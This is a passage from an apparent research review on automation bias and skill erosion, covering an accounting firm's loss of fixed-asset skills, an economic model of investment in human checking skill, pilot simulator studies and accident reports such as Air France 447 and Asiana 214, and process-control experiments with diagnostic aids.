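In all the colonoscopy studies, the specialists still did a good deal of work unaided or returned to it, but an organisation can use automation for years without anyone doing the work by hand. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied an accounting firm where this had happened. Its software handled fixed-asset accounting, which means tracking the value of clients' buildings and machines and spreading their cost over the years of use. iTnews' *AI and skillsets* reports that the firm stopped using the software during a major organisational change. Its accountants then couldn't do the task, which caused serious problems for clients.

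For example, a client might buy a machine for €100,000, expect to use it for ten years and charge €10,000 a year to the accounts. If the client sells it after six years for €45,000, the accountant has to know that the machine is still recorded in the books at €40,000, so the sale produced a gain of €5,000. This is easy for someone who understands the method, but someone who has only ever typed purchase dates and prices into the software may not know which figures to subtract, or notice if the software gets them wrong.

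Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe the firm's loss of this understanding as a set of reinforcing loops. Growing reliance on the software made both the staff and the organisation complacent. Complacent accountants were less aware of what the software was doing, made less effort to maintain their own competence, and assessed its output less carefully. Their skills eroded, and the researchers note that workers and managers may both fail to recognise such a loss. An accountant who no longer has an expected figure in mind has lost an independent reference point, so the software's errors become harder to see as the skill needed to correct them disappears.

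*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* argues that organisations have to let obsolete skills go to benefit from technology at all, but that losing skills becomes a problem when workers "remain accountable for tasks for which they lack sufficient understanding". The firm's accountants were in that position, and so is a control room operator who has formal authority over a valve but no longer knows how to choose its setting.

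The firm's accounting manager still considered the software highly beneficial, according to Rinta-Kahila (2024), and thought that complacency had simply caught his team off guard. He may have been right about the software overall, since several years of cheaper accounting could be worth more than one difficult period, but the case does not settle that question. Nor can one firm show how common the problem is, especially as firms whose staff coped well after losing a system are less likely to attract researchers. Unlike the colonoscopy studies, however, the case documents specialists who were unable to do a core task after their organisation had stopped doing it unaided.

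### How an organisation comes to depend on a model

Dependence probably develops in several stages, with weaker evidence for the later ones. Gan and Gan note that existing studies don't isolate the central link, which is whether a change in practice affects people's later ability to detect errors on their own. The earlier pipe factory example can illustrate the full sequence.

At first, the inspectors still read each X-ray unaided, and engineers compare their verdicts with the model's. Researchers have documented this stage well because many trials take place in it. The Japanese hospital with AI in half its rooms was in a similar position for three years. This is the best time to learn about the model because the factory has an independent verdict for each weld. Getting both verdicts is expensive, however, and the factory needs only one.

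Inspectors then start from the model's verdict, which appears beside each image, as in the earlier example. Snellman documented this step among weather forecasters. A factory could take it just by changing a screen layout, without anyone deciding that inspectors should stop forming their own view first.

At this stage, routine unaided work stops and nobody reads images without the model any more. The accounting firm is a documented case of this and its consequences. Organisations usually stop unaided work to save money. Vu and colleagues cite companies that reported saving 50% of costs, or 3,000 hours of work a month, by automating office processes. A manager who has seen the inspectors and the model agree for a year will find it hard to justify paying for both.

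The factory then adjusts its staffing and training to the new routine. It might hire fewer inspectors, shorten their training or promote people for speed. This is mostly an inference from ordinary budgeting, in which hours counted as savings are no longer available for practice. None of the studies described here tracked staffing and unaided performance together.

An organisation can also have enough staff overall but too few with a particular ability. Gan and Gan give the example of ICLR, a machine-learning conference where submissions rose by 59.8% between 2024 and 2025. The number of reviewers more than doubled, but the number of area chairs, who reconcile the reviews and help make the decisions, rose by only 31.9%. Each area chair therefore had 14.1 papers to handle on average, up from 11.6. Automation did not cause this shortage, but a factory could similarly employ plenty of people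 who approve a model's output and very few who can resolve a disagreement about a weld.

Finally, recruits arrive who have never worked without the model. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, use the term "never-skilling" for failing to acquire a competence that should have formed. They distinguish it from "mis-skilling", in which someone acquires a flawed competence that looks like real learning. Their paper is conceptual and concerns medical training. In one of its examples, a junior doctor has a flawless AI-written note but struggles to explain the reasoning behind it.

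Gan and Gan also cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which AI assistance affected how well people learned a programming library, depending on how they used it. An effect on recruits is therefore plausible, but it is still only a prediction that whole generations of industrial specialists will be unable to work alone. The results for inexperienced endoscopists in Norway don't contradict this prediction, because each had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began.

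Never-skilling would also be harder to detect than skill decay. The factory can compare an experienced inspector's unaided score with an earlier one, but a recruit has no earlier score. It would have to compare recruits with people who trained before the model arrived, and those people eventually retire. After that, the factory could still find out how many defective welds its inspectors miss, but not whether they would have caught more with different training.

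### Gan and Gan's model of investment in skill

The accounting firm gradually became dependent without noticing, whereas the organisation in Gan and Gan's economic model gives up skill deliberately. It uses an automated checker that sometimes fails, and decides how much to spend on keeping its people able to find errors. It anticipates the loss of skill, and in the main example it bears the full cost of every error that gets through.

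The argument depends on how human and automated evidence combine. In the model, an organisation's ability to tell errors from correct work depends on a total amount of evidence:

*E* = 0.25 + *K* + *C*

The 0.25 is what people without special training can contribute, *K* is the contribution of trained skill, and *C* is the contribution of the checker, which is zero when the checker has failed. If the organisation accepts false alarms on 5% of correct items, the share of errors it detects is

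detection = Φ(√*E* − 1.645)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a score into a probability. Detection can't exceed 100%, so once the total is high, further evidence adds very little.

In the illustration, two organisations have the same modest skill, *K* = 0.48, and each is considering adding one more unit. While the checkers work, the extra unit would raise detection from about 53% to 64% in the organisation with a weak checker (*C* = 2.25), but only from 99.3% to 99.5% in the one with a strong checker (*C* = 16). When the checkers fail, it would raise detection from about 21% to 37% in both. The checker is out of action about a fifth of the time, so the average gain is roughly 11 percentage points with the weak checker and 3 with the strong one. If the extra skill costs more than a 3-point gain is worth but less than an 11-point gain is worth, only the organisation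 with the weak checker will pay for it.

A better checker makes human skill less valuable because people and the checker partly do the same job. If people mattered only when the checker failed, improving it would not by itself make their skill less valuable. Gan and Gan also find that when the checker is weak and the limit on false alarms is very strict, a little more evidence from the checker can instead make human skill more valuable.

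Their full simulation follows three organisations over many periods, with both practice and training available. It compares them after the checker has worked without interruption for a long time and then fails:

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Skill (*K*) | Detection with checker working | When it first fails | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
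| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the strong checker drops from detecting 99.3% of errors to 21.5% because almost all its evidence came from the checker. Without the checker, *E* is only 0.25 + 0.48 = 0.73. People with no training for the task would detect 12.6%. In the organisation with the weak checker, *E* is still 0.25 + 5.12 = 5.37, which is enough to detect 75.0%. Most of the difference between the two disappears within ten periods because both start rebuilding at once.

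All of these figures are simulated, and nobody has measured such a drop in a real organisation. The 21.5% is also a worst case, because it follows a long period in which the organisation did not need its people's skill.

The organisation with the strong checker also makes a sensible choice on the model's terms. Averaged over working and failed periods, it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weak checker. During failures it misses more, 41.3% compared with 23.0%. When Gan and Gan start the organisations with equal skill, the lowest achievable cost per period, including harm from errors and skill maintenance, falls from 1.835 with the weak checker to 0.701 with the strong one. To be safe during failures as well, an organisation would have to maintain more skill than it does under the lowest-cost policy.

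The model leaves out one of the most dangerous possibilities, that the checker fails and nobody realises. In the model, organisations recognise a failure immediately and start retraining. A factory whose checker has started passing defective welds after a change of steel might approve them for months, with no reason to rebuild its inspectors' skill. But the model may exaggerate the danger for organisations that can wait. If the factory can hold back its pipes until the checker works again, the inspectors' low detection rate without it does much less harm.

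Foresight also fails to protect other people when they, rather than the organisation, bear most of the harm from errors. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm keeps a skill level of 0.57 instead of 2.46, and detects 23% of errors when the checker first fails instead of 50%. Warning its managers about skill loss would change nothing, because they have already allowed for it. The accounting firm might have acted on such a warning, since it apparently didn't know what it was losing. A regulator who finds that a plant's operators can no longer work unaided would therefore need to know whether the managers overlooked the loss or accepted it. Informing the managers may be enough if they overlooked it, but if they accepted it, the regulator would need to impose liability or require a minimum level of unaided skill.

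## Evidence from aviation

Airline pilots worked with extensive automation long before most factories had advisory systems, so aviation has some of the oldest evidence on automation bias and skill decay. Researchers have staged wrong and missing alerts in simulators and tested how well pilots fly with the automation switched off. Accident investigators have reconstructed what crews did when automation failed or behaved unexpectedly in flight.

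### A false engine fire

In the best-known experiment with professionals, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (*Automation Bias*, 1998) had 25 pilots of highly automated airliners fly simulated trips in which the automation sometimes failed. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the flights ran from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400.

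During the flight, the crew alerting system gave a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available, but virtually all the pilots shut down the engine anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

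A shutdown can be reasonable, since leaving a burning engine running may do far more harm than shutting down a working one. The pilots' justification is harder to defend. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, writes that pilots in this study and a later one justified the shutdown by several indicators of fire that they "remembered" but that had not been present. Mosier calls this phantom memory and suggests that experience can contribute to it, because experienced pilots tend to see what they expect to see. The pilots may have believed at the time that they saw the indicators, or may have filled them in later to make sense of what they had done. In either case, if an airline had asked these pilots whether they had checked the alert, they would have answered sincerely but incorrectly.

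The study had only 25 pilots, but nearly all of them shut down the engine, which is enough to show that this was the usual response to this alarm. It can't show how pilots respond to false alarms in general, because everyone faced the same staged fire, an emergency that pilots learn to treat as urgent. The pilots also knew they were in a simulator, where something is likely to go wrong and a mistaken shutdown would harm no one.

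Pilots check more when they notice a conflict. In a 2007 study by Mosier and others, pilots who received contradictory information took longer to reach a diagnosis, looked at more information and double-checked it more often. Pilots under time pressure searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses. An engine fire alert also puts pilots under time pressure.

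### Students with and without an aid

The pilot study had no group flying without the alerting system, so it could not show how many errors the automation itself caused. Skitka's team addressed this by testing 80 undergraduates, half of whom had an automated aid. Each student used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. The aid announced these events and recommended the response. The researchers told the students with the aid that it could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

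Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%, and only one student followed none. In the discussion section, Skitka gives their accuracy on the unannounced events as 65%, but the average number of misses implies 59%.

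The report also gives totals for the routine events, so subtraction shows how the students did on the 12 events where the aid failed:

| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events where the aid worked | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events where the aid failed | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid added about 0.13 correct responses for each event it handled properly and subtracted about 0.52 for each one it got wrong. If those rates held, it would raise the total as long as it failed on fewer than about one event in five. This calculation counts every error equally, but in an aircraft a single missed warning could matter more than dozens of late radio calls.

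On average, these students estimated that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so they did not think it was infallible. They tracked the target no more accurately than the other group and found the session just as difficult. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people neglect the gauges because they move their attention to another task. Some may have made less effort to watch the gauges. Those who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

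The strength of this experiment is its comparison group. Both groups faced the same unannounced events, so the extra omission errors came from having the aid. The size of the effect may be different for airline pilots. The participants were undergraduates with a few minutes' practice and no professional habits, and the aid failed on 12% of events, which is much worse than an airline would accept.

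### A second crew member

Airliners have two pilots, and the second might catch what the first misses. Skitka's team tested this with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one student flew while both watched for events, and the co-pilot also solved multiplication problems to represent a real co-pilot's other duties.

Participants missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Having a partner made no significant difference to either number. If the two students in a pair had missed events independently, the pairs would have missed fewer than half as many as people working alone. An experiment of this size should easily have detected a benefit that large, but could have missed a small one. The multiplication task may also have kept the co-pilots too busy to help, although a real co-pilot is often busy too. Skitka reports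 that a parallel simulator study with professional crews found that automation bias persisted with two people in the cockpit.

The same experiment compared three kinds of training. Students who learned only that they could verify the aid's instructions followed, on average, 3.84 of the six wrong ones, and those who learned that they must verify them followed 3.31. Students who also learned about omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, followed 2.59. This last group followed significantly fewer wrong instructions than the other two but missed just as many unannounced events. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen had no effect.

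### Does accountability help?

If pilots rely on automation partly because they feel it shares the responsibility, making them answer for their decisions might help. Mosier and colleagues tried this in the 1998 pilot study and found no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) had also emphasised perceived accountability in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, in studies of two populations.

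The link between feeling accountable and checking more is a correlation, and conscientious pilots may simply do both. Better evidence came from an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 2000. They made students accountable for different aspects of their work, and those accountable for overall performance or for accurate decisions showed less automation bias. The pilots may have responded less than the students because they were already used to answering for their decisions. With only 25 pilots, the 1998 study could also have missed a moderate effect.

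### Sixteen pilots without their automation

All of these experiments concern errors made while the automation is on. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested what pilots could still do with parts of it turned off. It built on a 1971 study by Mengelkoch and others, in which newly trained pilots stopped flying for four months. The pilots kept most of their hand-eye skill, but their cognitive skills, including memory for procedures, got significantly worse.

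Casner and colleagues recruited 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots who averaged 17,844 flight hours. Each flew arrivals, approaches and missed approaches (breaking off a landing and climbing away) in a full simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. A second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but did not point out problems or suggest solutions.

The pilots' control skills held up fairly well, although only two of the 16 reported ever practising with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows which way to steer) turned off. On arrival, pilots strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 8% of cases on autopilot, 23% when flying by hand with the flight director and 15% by hand without it. These differences were not statistically significant. The missed approach was harder, and pilots strayed from 38% of their assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flown conditions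 and 6% in the other.

The pilots did worse at navigation. They had to follow a charted route using radio beacons instead of the flight computer, a skill they had all learned but no longer practised. They could generally tune the equipment and reach the first beacon, but seven of the 16 misjudged the point where they should have broken off the approach, six failed to fly the published heading afterwards and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without a significant error. Most of the serious mistakes came from failing to consult the chart, work out the aircraft's position and decide what to do next.

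The researchers also staged three instrument failures and secretly disabled the warnings that would normally announce them.

| Failure | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator wrong | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% triggered the stall warning |

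The pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong but had difficulty working out what it was and acting in time. All five who did not check another altimeter strayed from their altitude, as did seven of the 11 who checked one. The airspeed failure left no reliable airspeed reading in the cockpit. Half of the pilots triggered the stall warning four or more times, one of them 13 times.

Casner and colleagues describe three-quarters of the pilots in the altimeter failure as disregarding the flight director and following the faulty altimeter. This was not automation bias in the usual sense, since a pilot who obeyed the flight director would have done better. Advice to trust the raw instruments over the automation would have made this error worse, but comparing the two altimeters would have revealed it.

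The study measured the pilots only once, so it can't show how much their skills had declined. They all reported strong early training in navigation by beacon, but nobody had recorded how well they did it before they had flight computers. Some of the gap between their performance in control and navigation could reflect harder tasks or stricter scoring. Since the second pilot was not allowed to help, the error rates apply to individuals and overstate how often a normal crew would make errors.

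Every couple of minutes, the researchers also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (r = 0.56). With 16 pilots, the true correlation could lie anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their skill if they follow the flight closely while the computer navigates, but may lose it if they let their minds wander. Wandering thoughts could also have hurt performance on the day, without any loss of skill.

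### Recent practice and precise flying

A 2010 simulator study by Ebbatson and others examined whether airline pilots flew better by hand if they had done so more recently. Gan and Gan cite its finding that pilots' manual handling was related to their recent flying experience. Casner and colleagues read the study as evidence of "rustiness" that led to few operationally significant errors.

In 2016, Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand. Recent flight practice predicted performance better than total experience or the time since flight school. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings than short-haul pilots, flew less precisely.

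Different standards explain why this seems to contradict Casner and colleagues' finding that control skills survive without regular practice. Casner and colleagues counted deviations large enough to matter in operation, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how closely pilots followed the ideal path. A pilot could therefore become measurably less precise and still stay within safe limits.

Neither of the two studies shows that automation caused the difference. Long-haul captains may make only a few landings a month, so they would lack practice even without an autopilot. Long-haul and short-haul pilots also fly different aircraft. A stronger test would assign similar pilots to different amounts of hand-flying and retest them months later.

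### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls switched to a mode that no longer protected the aircraft against a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, slowed and stalled. Valid airspeed readings returned within about a minute, but the crew never identified the stall. The aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

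The BEA's findings only partly support the common claim that this accident proves automation erodes flying skill. The co-pilots had received no training in manual handling at high altitude, or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed there, which suggests a gap in training more than a loss of skill.

The crew may also have followed a wrong output. The flight director disappeared and came back several times, and the BEA thought its indications might have led the crew to believe that their actions were appropriate. If the co-pilot was following it when he raised the nose, he made a commission error, but the investigators could not establish that he was.

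The crew also failed to act on an automated output that was correct. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. Later it stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, because the measured speed had dropped so low that the system treated the data as invalid. When the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the data became valid and the warning started again. A pilot could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the stall. More hand-flying in ordinary conditions would probably not have prevented this confusion about what the automation was doing.

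### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco, and three of the 307 people on board died. The weather was clear, but the radio signal that guides aircraft down to that runway was out of service. According to the NTSB's 2014 report, the aircraft was too high on the approach, and the pilot flying selected an automatic mode that made the aircraft start to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, without realising that this stopped the automatic throttle from controlling speed. The target speed was 137 knots, and the aircraft slowed to about 103 before the crew tried, too late, to abort the landing.

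The central problem was mode confusion, a mistaken belief about which setting an automated system is in. Mosier describes an earlier case near Strasbourg in 1992, when a crew apparently entered "–33" to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. In the active mode, that entry commanded a descent of 3,300 feet a minute, and the aircraft hit a mountain. Both crews misunderstood what they had told the aircraft to do, rather than approving a wrong recommendation.

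Over-reliance still played a part at San Francisco. The airspeed was displayed in front of the pilots, and the NTSB attributed their failure to monitor it partly to reliance on automation, along with expectation, workload and fatigue. In this report's terms, that failure is an omission error. A pilot with perfect manual skill could have made the same error by assuming that the throttle was holding the speed.

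Lack of skill contributed too. The pilot flying was an experienced captain but had fewer than 45 hours in the 777, and the NTSB found his training in visual approaches inadequate. Asiana's policy encouraged full use of automation, and the investigators thought that more manual flying would have helped him. They had no earlier measurement of his unaided performance, so they could not tell whether he had lost skill at visual approaches or had never had much. *Flight rules for clinical AI*, a paper on lessons for medicine, cites the accident as evidence that the challenges of automation persist even in mature safety systems. The accident supports that claim but does not show which challenge matters most.

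### Why accidents cannot give a rate

Measuring how often crews miss automation failures requires counting the failures they caught as well as those they missed. Suppose automation gives dangerously misleading information on 100 flights, crews notice it on 99, and the other flight crashes. The accident files then contain only the crash. Crews caught 99% of the failures, but the files would look the same if there had been only two failures and crews had caught one, or 50%.

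Skill loss is even harder to count this way. A pilot who can no longer fly a precise approach by hand may never need to. Investigators look closely at training and practice after a crash, but nobody looks as closely at the thousands of pilots with similar records who landed safely. Accidents also have several causes, so the number attributed to automation depends on how the person counting divides the blame.

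Accident reports don't cover the accidents that automation prevents. They can still show that a particular chain of events is possible, and they can identify details that no experimenter would have thought to stage, such as a stall warning that comes back when the pilot responds correctly.

### The regulator's response

In 2013, six months before the Asiana accident, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to include manual flight in both training and normal operations. It cited an increase in manual handling errors and noted that continuous use of automation does not reinforce manual skills. Later that year, a joint working group of government and industry also recommended giving pilots opportunities to practise these skills.

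In 2016, three years after the FAA encouraged more practice in manual flight, the Department of Transportation's Inspector General examined the results. According to Gan and Gan's summary of the audit, the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots trained to use and monitor automation also stayed proficient in manual flight, and it was not well positioned to determine how often pilots flew manually.

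Since 2019, the FAA has required US airlines to train pilots in specified manual tasks in a simulator, including stall recovery and flying with unreliable airspeed, the situation that the Air France crew failed to handle. In 2022, the FAA issued further, non-binding guidance to airlines on manual flying. The rules in force in 2026 also require pilots to have made three take-offs and landings in the preceding 90 days. A pilot can meet that requirement while leaving the autopilot on for nearly all of the time between take-off and landing, so it does not fill the gap that the auditors found.

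Pilots still raise this concern. In October 2026, the safety consultant and former Boeing instructor Mohan Ranganathan told The New Indian Express that pilots were gradually losing their manual flying skills (*'Automation is eroding pilots' manual flying skills'*). The same month, Aviation Week's *Pilot Urges Fellow Aviators To Recognize Automation's Limits* reported that the pilot Alex Fiorini had told a safety meeting that pilots must know when automation stops helping. These are informed opinions, but they don't establish how much skill pilots have lost or whether the FAA's measures have slowed the loss.

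### Automation's contribution to safety

Flying without an autopilot demands continuous attention, and on long flights the resulting fatigue was dangerous. Macnamara and colleagues cite the FAA in concluding that automation has improved both safety and flight performance. Fatal accidents per flight have fallen dramatically since the early jet age, while automation has become far more extensive. Engines, weather radar, ground-proximity warnings and crew training improved over the same decades, so automation can't account for the whole decline. But the decline is hard to reconcile with the idea that automation has made flying more dangerous overall.

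The experimental findings are compatible with an overall gain from automation. Students with an aid did better overall but much worse when it failed. An airline could similarly have fewer accidents overall, with a larger share of the remaining ones involving crews who were slow to understand the automation or take over from it. That share could rise without such accidents becoming more common if automation eliminated other kinds.

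The safety record therefore supports keeping the automation, but it doesn't settle how much pilots should practise without it. Hand-flying with passengers on board carries some risk, as the larger speed deviations in Casner and colleagues' hand-flown arrivals suggest. Hand-flying also mainly exercises control skills, which had held up best. A pilot who turns off the autopilot but leaves the flight computer navigating gets little practice in keeping track of the route or diagnosing faults.

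## Evidence from process plants, nuclear control rooms and industrial inspection

Researchers have studied automation bias less in plants than in cockpits. Most of the plant experiments lasted a few hours and used simulators, with students or trainees in place of working operators. The best-known account of how automation changed operators' work in real plants comes from interviews in the 1980s.

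### Mill workers moved to the control room

In the early 1980s the social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff visited several American workplaces that were installing computers, including pulp and paper mills. Her book *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) describes them. Mill operators who had worked beside the equipment for years now sat in a control room and followed the process on screens. One told her that he used to judge a boiler by its sound and the colour of the fire, but that he now had only numbers and the boiler frightened him.

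Zuboff called the older kind of knowledge "action-centred" skill. Workers had acquired it by handling the equipment and often could not put it into words. Control room work required "intellective" skill, the ability to infer the state of unseen equipment from readings. Experienced operators could at least picture the boiler when they read the numbers, but recruits who started at the screen might have little experience of the equipment to draw on.

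Moving operators from the mill floor to screens took away several independent ways to check a reading. If a temperature sensor fails, an operator beside the boiler may notice that the fire looks wrong, while an operator at a screen may see only the false reading. But the screens brought together readings from across the mill that nobody on the floor could have seen at once. Zuboff thought that workers who learned to use them could understand the process better than before.

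Her interviews can't show whether they did, because she did not measure how often operators misjudged the process before and after the change. Some of the fear may have passed as people got used to the screens. Because the screens mainly displayed measurements, her evidence is more about losing direct contact with the plant than about following a model's advice.

### A diagnostic aid that fails

The most detailed experiments on wrong advice in process control come from Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology. Participants supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system, which keeps cabin oxygen, pressure and other conditions within limits. The system runs by itself until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks. An aid then raises an alarm, names the fault and lists the steps to take. The participant orders a repair, which takes a minute, and controls the affected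 part by hand in the meantime.

To check a diagnosis, participants click on a tank level, a flow rate or a graph, which then appears for ten seconds. The researchers can see which readings each person opened and compare them with those needed to confirm the diagnosis. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that two to four readings are enough for most faults.

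Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested whether experiencing a diagnostic aid's failures helps people more than only being warned about them. They trained 24 engineering students and later excluded one who had not followed instructions. The students first spent a session learning to find faults by hand. They were then warned that the aid could fail and that they should check it, and they practised with it. For about half of them, the aid missed two of ten faults during practice.

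All the students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes and faced 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, failed to report the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Warning only | Warning and experience of unreported faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Missed the first unreported fault | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the second unreported fault | 22% | 18% |

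Most students who had received only a warning did not watch the system closely enough. A single real failure apparently changed this, since they did almost as well as the others on the next unreported fault. With about ten students in each group, one person shifts these percentages by nine or ten points, but the gap at the first unreported fault is too large to attribute to chance.

Having experienced the aid's failure to report faults did not protect students against its wrong diagnosis. Overall, 74% ordered the repair it recommended, with almost no difference between the groups. By then the aid had failed to report two faults in every student's session, so they had reason to doubt it. They seem to have learned that it could overlook a fault but not that it could misidentify one.

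On average, the students opened 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis. During the first nine faults, those who later caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89%, and those who followed it had opened 49%. Most of the errors therefore came from incomplete checking, but about a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading that could have exposed it. They either trusted the aid more than the readings or did not take in what the readings meant.

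In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues summarise, the group instead exposed people to wrong diagnoses during training. Those participants checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely while the aid was silent. People learned to guard against the kind of failure they had experienced in training, and apparently no other.

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. These results qualify that conclusion. Training with unreported faults greatly reduced omission errors at the first failure, at least on the same day, but did not reduce commission errors.

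### Wrong advice compared with no advice

The share of people who follow a wrong diagnosis varies a lot even on this one simulator. Manzey and colleagues report 21% in one earlier study and about 75% in another. Such a wide range on similar tasks is a good reason not to quote any single figure as the rate at which operators accept wrong advice.

The experiments give more consistent evidence that a failure changes people's behaviour more than a long run of good advice does. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, varied how long participants worked with the aid before it failed and whether this was their first or second failure, and found that failures had the stronger effect. This is encouraging for plants whose advisory systems fail occasionally and noticeably, but less so for plants whose systems fail once in several years or without anyone finding out.

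Wrong advice also does more damage than no advice. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, people completed several trials of a similar simulation with an aid that made no errors. The aid then either disappeared or gave wrong advice. People who lost the aid became slower and somewhat less accurate, while those who received wrong advice lost much more accuracy. A plant could therefore cope well with an outage of its advisory system and still be in trouble when the system is running but gives wrong advice.

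Manzey and colleagues also asked whether people rely more on an aid that does more of the work. They gave 56 engineering students either no aid or one of three: an aid that only diagnosed the fault, one that also recommended actions, or one that carried out those actions once the student approved. The aids improved performance and reduced workload. Students with the most automated aid had some difficulty returning to manual control, but complacency and automation bias appeared regardless of how much the aid did.

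Manzey and colleagues describe a contrary result from a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and others, in which an aid carried out its plan automatically unless the participant vetoed it. People using it spent more time checking its diagnoses than people who carried out the steps themselves, and they coped better when the automation broke down completely. The two conditions also differed in time pressure, so the amount of automation may not explain the result.

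The participants in the Berlin experiments were students with hours of training, and their wrong diagnoses endangered no one. They also met several failures in an afternoon, whereas an operator might wait years for one. But they had learned to diagnose faults by hand shortly before the test, so skill lost through long disuse can't explain why they followed wrong advice.

### Recommendations in the formaldehyde plant

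Researchers in Dublin, Turin and elsewhere have published a series of papers on the simulated formaldehyde plant described at the start of this report. The papers draw on the same experiment, with different numbers of participants depending on the data available, so they don't count as independent confirmation of one another.

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) compared 23 people who had written procedures on a screen with 25 who also had the suggestion box. Most were master's students, and the researchers acknowledge that the participants had no real experience as control room operators.

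Each participant handled three upsets. In one, the tank's pressure controller failed. In another, the main nitrogen supply failed and the operator had to switch to a backup. In the most complex, a temperature controller failed, and the operator had to call a supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating while someone repaired the fault on site. People with the suggestion box were faster:

| Upset | Reduction in average time to the first step | Reduction in average time to the main corrective action |
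|---|---|---|
| Pressure controller | 61% | 24% (not significant) |
| Nitrogen supply | 76% | 57% |
| Temperature controller | 38% (not significant) | 14% (not significant) |

Mietkiewicz and colleagues also measured situation awareness, a person's grasp of what a system is doing and what it will do next. They questioned participants at three points during each upset and asked them to rate their own awareness afterwards. People with the suggestion box scored significantly lower on the questions than the other group, but their self-ratings were no different, so they apparently did not realise that they understood less.

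Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that people who work through a procedure take longer but learn more about the situation. The suggestion box may also have given participants one more thing to read while they answered questions. In either case, poorer awareness did little harm in this experiment because the advice was good, but an operator would need that awareness to notice bad advice.

The evidence that the suggestion box reduced workload is weaker than the paper's conclusion implies. Participants' overall workload scores were much the same with and without it (p = 0.59). Of the six components of the score, only frustration was significantly lower with the box. Heart rates were also lower, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

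A later paper, *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025), found better evidence of lower mental effort. In data from 41 participants, people with the suggestion box had pupils about 5–9% smaller during critical alarms. Pupils widen with mental effort, though they also respond to light. The reported p-value of 0.003 overstates the certainty, because the analysis treats 91 measurements from at most 41 people as if each came from a different person. Differences in pulse, skin temperature and sweating were not significant. Lower effort also isn't necessarily an improvement, because an operator who has stopped checking the plant makes less effort too.

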